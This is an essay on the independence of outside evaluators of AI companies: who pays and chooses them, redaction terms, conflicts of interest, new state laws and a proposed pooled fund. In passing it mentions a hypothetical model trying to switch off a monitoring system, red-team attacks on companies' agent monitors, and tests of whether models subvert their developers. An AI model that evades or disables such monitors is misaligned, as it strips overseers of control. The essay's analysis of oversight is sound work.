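In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The first came from Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. It acknowledged there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

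Accenture's other business ties to Claude may create a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. Stanciuc reported that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI. If it found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product it relies on and its clients may use. Share analysts were in a similar position when their banks wanted other work from the companies they covered. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic's money, but Faculty is far smaller.

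The agreement with METR is different because METR takes no fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" and agreed that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

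METR's first big report under this kind of access shows how the right to redact can work in practice. From August to October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

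According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could see the conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

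A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason is plausible, since competitors could use a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research, but without the full report even a parliamentary committee has to rely on METR's word.

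METR's access still helped the public a great deal. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison without seeing the private version.

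### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). Their access is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI gives each organization some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), depending on what the evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise.

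Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect a model planning to do so. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

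Apollo also agreed to limits on publishing what it learns in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI researcher mentions that a model once tried to switch off a monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI is hiding something serious or protecting a trivial secret.

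METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it can't investigate a problem in other runs. A developer that knew which of its runs had gone badly could steer an evaluator away from them. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its largest run is a sensible place to start.

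Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Questions | Access | Publication |
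|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Broad scope covering models, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard when the deal began |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free computing from Anthropic | METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and makes its own assessments | Employee-like | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
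| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | METR sets priorities within one training run | Checkpoints and records from that run | METR's general approach is to disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No fee mentioned in the terms Mowshowitz quotes | Four specified claims | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can request redactions and withhold confirmation |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee mentioned in the terms Mowshowitz quotes | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings public |

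Evaluators have proposed their own terms. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want companies to:

- use evaluators that control what they write, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings
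- embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report disagreements
- allow publication after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
- protect evaluators from retaliation, partly through funding that will continue after an unflattering report
- give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees.

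Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with the first condition, and OpenAI's access terms do not meet the last. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it includes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the Forum would allow.

### METR's money and its verdicts

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes mainly from donations, plus a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It could therefore probably keep operating if it lost any one donor.

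METR does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies as tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked a report could stop supplying free tokens, but METR could presumably find the money to buy them for any model on public sale. If the company withdrew access to its private records, METR could not buy that access back. Donors may also give to METR partly because companies grant it access, in which case losing access would eventually reduce its donations too.

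So far METR has been willing to criticise the companies that give it access, though its reviews of Anthropic also include favourable findings. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model presented its evidence clearly on the whole.

In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model, or a weaker one, automating research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The argument relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR's updated *Review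 of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate.

METR continued to criticize AI companies after it got closer access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and, with a researcher from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both and published the results.

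A rating agency that feared losing a client would not have published these reports. But in its May and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, that the risk was low. METR may have been right. Even so, the reviews don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and the developer stood to lose billions of dollars.

### The case against the evaluators' independence

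Some critics think other ties matter more than fees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

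The experiments on auditors partly support this worry. Advisers in the company valuation study leaned towards their own side even when they had nothing to gain from it, and they barely noticed they were doing so. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for months could start to see problems as they do. But that closeness also lets the evaluator find out what is going on, so a designer can't simply ban it.

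*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, one of METR's supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. The likely reply is that many of the people involved have sold or given away their AI shares, but Bak-Coleman thinks the public would still have good reason to doubt the arrangement.

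These connections could bias evaluators, but they do not show that the evaluators' reports are wrong, or in which direction. Many of the donors worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and might prefer overly alarmed evaluators to overly lenient ones. The connections probably do give evaluators a shared outlook, so agreement among several evaluators with the same funders is less reassuring.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in the standard.

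The checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Readers could learn of the talks only because METR went beyond the checklist and disclosed them in the same report. Another person, a researcher, left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The move doesn't appear in that report's checklist.

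AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI's training, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. (There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and an investor in a competitor has no obvious reason to want OpenAI to look good.)

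A few more questions on the form would easily close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also raises a problem that no disclosure form can fix, which is that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. In its letter, the Forum acknowledges that its conditions are not comprehensive and that someone needs to enforce them.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Embedded evaluation is too new to have much of a record, but public tests of AI models have already had problems with selective reporting and undisclosed funding. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers advertise their rankings.

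In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the Arena had let a few developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Such versions can score differently by luck alone. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data on users' votes, which a developer can use to train models that do well there. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

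The Arena replied that every developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public could not use. This defence has some merit, because a developer that tests 27 versions and releases the best has improved its product, even if luck also raised the score. But the public gets that improvement only if the developer releases the version that earned the score. An experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation ranked second in April 2025, but the version Meta had released came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

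Meta said it experiments with all kinds of custom versions. The Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that this one was customised. It also agreed to change how often different models appear in votes, but did not accept the researchers' proposal to publish every private score. Later in 2025 the company behind the Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers, so some of the firms it ranks are now its customers.

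### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

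Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch has since published the terms and withheld from OpenAI the answers to some of the problems.

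When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, since the two tests used different versions of both the model and the problem set, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power. OpenAI's money could hardly have affected how Epoch marked the answers, because they are either right or wrong. The trouble was that OpenAI could have seen the problems in advance, and readers of its announcement had no way to take this into account.

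### How far AI evaluators resemble rating agencies

| Question | AI evaluators in late 2026 | Compared with ratings of mortgage CDOs |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the provider? | Donors in METR's case, the developer in Accenture's | Often better |
| Who chooses the provider? | The developer | The same |
| When does the provider earn its reward? | When the developer renews its access or contract | Similar, though often with access in place of fees |
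| Who can suppress a report? | The developer can refuse access or redact evidence, but METR and Apollo can publish their conclusions | Somewhat better |
| When does the truth arrive? | Perhaps only after a serious accident | Worse |
| What hangs on the result? | Mainly the developer's reputation and its own decisions | Much less so far |

AI evaluators most resemble the rating agencies in their dependence on a few companies. A few large banks brought the agencies most of their CDO business, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An evaluator that falls out with one of these developers loses a large part of what there is to study, even if donations fund its work.

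The most important difference from credit ratings is that no rule yet makes a developer obtain a particular grade from an evaluator before it releases a model. Much of the pressure on rating agencies came from rules that made investors hold highly rated securities. The lack of such a rule for AI models probably explains part of METR's freedom to criticise, and a law that required a pass could reduce that freedom.

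Having few evaluators helps in one way, because a developer that wants a respected outside opinion can't easily replace METR with someone more lenient. That could change as Accenture and others build up their evaluation businesses, especially if developers can still choose who evaluates them.

AI evaluation also lacks the kind of record that lets people check ratings of company bonds. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to disprove. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company that has discussed becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators,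 has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Even good results on existing tests are hard to interpret, because a company's training may just have taught its models to do well on them. An AI developer can cause this without meaning to, by training a model against tests like the ones its evaluators use. CDO designers did something similar deliberately with the rating agencies' software.

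## Designing a better arrangement for AI evaluation

AI developers choose their own evaluators, and the three US states that set up outside evaluation by law in 2026 left that choice with them. The laws forbid some bad practices, and one law requires large developers to hire an auditor, but none stops a developer from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

### What the new laws require

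Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the similar laws in California and New York don't require this.

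Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of information it removed and why.

The audit checks only whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means writing, publishing and following its own safety plan. A developer that follows a weak plan could therefore get a clean report. The penalties are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a $1 million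 fine is 0.002 percent of revenue.

California's law gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An earlier version would have created a commission to publish safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but under the final law the agency only has to consider existing standards.

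Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it, according to the state legislature's research office (OLR 2026). Companies decide whether to take part. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, notes that companies that pass get evidence they can use in court. They can use it only against private claims for injury or property damage, and not if they acted recklessly or misled the IVO.

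This combination is risky because a developer can compare five definitions of acceptable risk, choose the easiest, and use the result to defend itself against lawsuits. But the pilot includes one good safeguard. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault.

Kalkar and colleagues list two stronger proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law by October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess the largest developers every six months. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would also require audits twice a year, by organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. It would protect these auditors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct,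 so people harmed by a careless audit could not sue for negligence, the claim that succeeded against S&P in Australia. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer that may hire any licensed auditor can still look for a lenient one.

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on developers. Companies must use standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, in which case the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 also asks companies to use outside evaluators, but makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

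### Proposals that change who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. Its administrator would collect fees from AI companies in advance, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. A separately governed body would decide which evaluators are qualified. Evaluators would bid by submitting a testing plan. The administrator would reject inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest, and could rotate the work among qualified evaluators. A company could not choose its own evaluator, but could object to one with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

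The fees have to be compulsory because a voluntary fund depends on its donors. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta, which put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta, but the Board still needs Meta to replenish the trust. By contrast, US law has made drug companies help pay for the government's safety reviews since 1992.

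The proposal has three weaknesses. The public would get only a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, while the company and the oversight body would get the full evidence. Comparing bids on cost could push prices below the cost of careful work, as happened with Gujarat's audits, although price is not meant to be the only criterion. The proposal also comes from people who work at organisations involved in AI evaluation, some of which could presumably bid for the fund's work.

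In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit can establish. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. They recommend the second level, which requires more private information and covers the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any major deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

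Putting the level on every report would help readers, because "independently audited" can now mean almost anything. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for auditors, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. The waiting periods would address the recent jobs that the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist misses. Brundage and colleagues urge people to explore alternatives to payment by the developer, but they leave open who should pay.

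A government can also do the evaluations itself. It doesn't need developers' business, but it may struggle to match their salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff.

Government evaluators can still depend on others for computing and access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test, but there is no record of it running a model. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence.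 The sample is small and the evidence comes from documents, but it makes sense that an evaluator needs the means to run its tests as well as the freedom to design them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the public sees | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | Developer or donors | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually nobody |
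| California | Developer, if it takes part | Developer | No duty to publish assessments | State agency, which can end a designation |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | No designated body |
| Connecticut | Probably the developer | Developer, from up to five | Participation must be transparent | State department, which can withdraw approval |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | All covered companies | Fund administrator | Statement of scope, result and limits | Oversight body, by reviewing a sample of work |
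| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | Government | Whatever the government releases | Usually parliament or a state auditor |

### A simulation of evaluators that sell to developers

Dave and colleagues studied how an evaluator's dependence on developers' money might affect the wider AI market. In their simulation, language models play AI developers, investors and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds. In one setup, the evaluator is a company that sells services to the developers it ranks. Developers can pay to submit up to ten versions of a model each round and publish the best score. Paying customers also get early information about what new tests will reward.

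The researchers ran this version only twice with language models, and compared each run with a matching one in which the evaluator sold nothing. Both times, the gap between published scores and how well the models served users grew slightly. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

In another 30 runs, which used simple rules instead of language models, the market became more concentrated. It became less concentrated in the two runs with language models, but neither result was statistically reliable. The simulation's design also almost guaranteed the wider gap in scores, because publishing the best of ten noisy scores raises the published score by itself. The simulation therefore provides very little evidence about real markets.

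Its main study, on secret test questions, used many more runs. Keeping the questions secret made scores a better guide to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests, but a worse one on the other three, where the secret questions gave more weight to skills the models were already good at. A test of clinical reasoning, for example, gave more weight to general reasoning and less to medical knowledge. The researchers built these differences into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are. But an evaluator that keeps questions secret should check that they measure what the test is meant to measure.

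### A complete design

Suppose a law covers six developers, and a fund arranges 40 evaluations a year at a fixed price of $3 million each. The fund's budget might look like this.

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 40 evaluations | $120 million |
| 8 repeats by a different team | $24 million |
| Disputes, incidents and retests | $16 million |
| Better tests, training and new evaluators | $25 million |
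| Administration, security and publication | $15 million |
| Total | $200 million |

If the six developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.2 percent raises $200 million a year, which pays for everything. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least that much each year on building evaluation capacity with Accenture, so the total is not unrealistic. The law sets the formula for the levy, and developers pay a year in advance so that none of them can withhold money during an evaluation.

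Suppose a developer has a system meant to catch its AI agents when they try to do something forbidden. The developer hands over a fixed version of the system before it knows who will test it. The administrator finds that four of the five qualified evaluators have the right skills, and excludes one of those four because it recently hired somebody from the developer. A public draw then selects one of the remaining three, with better odds for those with better records, such as 40, 35 and 25 percent.

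Including repeats, each evaluator gets about ten assignments a year on average, worth around $29 million. A developer that dislikes a report can't take any of that work away.

Before testing starts, the evaluator registers a plan with the administrator. The plan gives the question, the version, the tests and the results that would justify each conclusion. In this case, the evaluator plans 300 varied attempts to get past the monitoring system and will conclude that it catches at least 99 percent of attempts only if it catches all 300. If the system's true miss rate were 1 percent and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 5 percent chance of catching them all.

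Suppose the developer then allows time for only 100 attempts, and the system catches every one. A system that misses 1 percent of attempts would still have a 37 percent chance of catching all 100, so the evaluator reports "not enough evidence" and explains why. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend allowing this result, because otherwise a developer could get a better report by withholding information. The evaluator can still report problems it finds outside the plan, as long as it labels them exploratory.

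The evaluator receives $0.9 million when it finishes collecting data, $1.2 million when it delivers evidence that another team can inspect, and $0.9 million for the final report. It gets the same amount whatever it finds, and it still gets full payment if the developer stops cooperating.

Since the payment is flat, a lazy evaluator could report "not enough evidence" every time. To discourage this, after the evaluator files its report, a second draw selects one evaluation in five for another team to repeat without seeing the first team's answer. If the second team reaches a firm conclusion with the same access, and an expert panel agrees with it, the first evaluator is less likely to be chosen for work in future draws.

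The second draw has to come after the report, because it is valuable to know in advance which work someone will check. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges, including that it had used leaked lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect.

Suppose an evaluator could still expect a favourable report to bring it $2 million of consulting work. If one report in five is repeated and the repeats are always right, the penalty would have to be more than $10 million to deter a false report. An evaluator with a 15 percent profit margin makes about $4.3 million a year from the fund, so it would have to lose its place for more than two years. That is too harsh when a failed repeat may only reflect an honest disagreement. A better solution is to ban evaluators from doing any other work for the developers, which reduces the temptation.

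The administrator publishes the plan, the finding and the evidence. The developer can ask for redactions, but an arbitrator decides whether to allow them. The regulator and any team that repeats the evaluation see the full report.

### Experts, security and delay

The most immediate problem is finding enough people. If each evaluation takes six people four months, as Apollo's project at OpenAI does, the 48 evaluations and repeats would need 96 specialists working all year. Kalkar and colleagues warn that few people are qualified, and that many of them work for developers or their contractors. Excluding people with recent ties to developers would leave even fewer. The fund could start with ten evaluations and two repeats a year, which would need 24 specialists, and train more before it expands.

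Security is a harder problem because every team that sees an unreleased model or a company's private records is another possible source of leaks, and repeat evaluations add more teams. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* predicts that tighter security will make outside access more difficult. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises, which seems a fair exchange for access to everything relevant.

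Software can also let evaluators analyse data without seeing or copying it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes a government project to develop such methods. These methods should work well for questions set in advance, such as how often a monitoring system raised an alarm, but they are less suited to an evaluator who needs to read through records looking for something unexpected.

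Evaluation can also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a four-month evaluation may describe a model the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest regular in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company manages safety, with extra reviews for major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring between reviews. Each finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. The fund could therefore spend most of its money reviewing things that outlast a single model, and give each new model a shorter test for important changes.

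### Keeping the fund independent

Developers could still lobby the fund, a risk with any pooled fund, and evaluators would lobby it for higher fees and fewer competitors. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping both groups out of its management, having a publicly accountable body approve its budget, and publishing an independent audit of its accounts every year.

These rules can't guarantee independence, and a captured fund could do more damage than a captured evaluator because it assigns all the work. The law should therefore also protect evaluators outside the fund. If METR can still investigate a company with donors' money, it may notice questions that the fund avoids. Developers should not be able to cite the fund's evaluations as a reason to refuse all other evaluators.

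Many evaluators share an outlook with one another and with developers' staff, and paying them independently won't change that. A second team that repeats an evaluation might therefore make the same mistake as the first. The fund could require at least two of the five evaluators to come from other fields, such as computer security or aviation safety, and have each repeat done by a team with a different background from the first. The newcomers might do worse work at first, so they would need training and access to the same tools.

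Kalkar and colleagues also think current plans focus too much on catastrophes, and want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. This would bring in people with different concerns, but it would spread a small number of experts over far more work.

### Scoring evaluators without a catastrophe

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which evaluators were right. Repeat evaluations provide some evidence, but eight a year would average fewer than two per evaluator.

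The fund can learn faster by giving evaluators AI models with faults that researchers have planted. Suppose each evaluator gets six a year, mixed in with its other work where possible. After three years, an evaluator that finds 90 percent of such faults has a 73 percent chance of having found at least 16 of the 18. One that finds 60 percent has less than a 1 percent chance of doing so. The fund could use these results to set the odds in its draws.

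These tests measure how well evaluators find the kinds of fault that researchers thought to plant. A dangerous model might have a different kind of fault or be better at hiding it. Reports of real incidents can help. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and evaluators could forecast how many each company will have. The fund could score those forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Serious incidents should be rare, though, so a good score would still be little evidence of how well an evaluator judges the worst risks.

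### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for stricter AI laws object to evaluation altogether. They argue that developers should have to prove their work is safe, whereas evaluators look for proof that a model is dangerous while development continues. In their view, this puts the burden of proof on the public and makes companies look responsible without forcing them to change anything.

The criticism applies well to a bill that Anthropic drafted. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If the evidence was unclear, the developer could carry on.

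A law can instead decide what happens when there is not enough evidence. In the monitoring example, the evaluator managed only 100 of its 300 planned attempts. A permissive law would let the developer use the system anyway, while a precautionary law would make the developer wait until the evaluator had finished the other 200. The evaluator's work and report would be the same under either law.

The precautionary law would also make a favourable report worth much more, possibly billions of dollars, which would put evaluators under the kind of pressure that regulation put on the rating agencies. A government that wants developers to prove their models are safe should therefore first stop them from choosing their own evaluators. If Illinois required a favourable audit before release but still let developers pick the auditor, it would repeat one of the main mistakes of the credit rating system.
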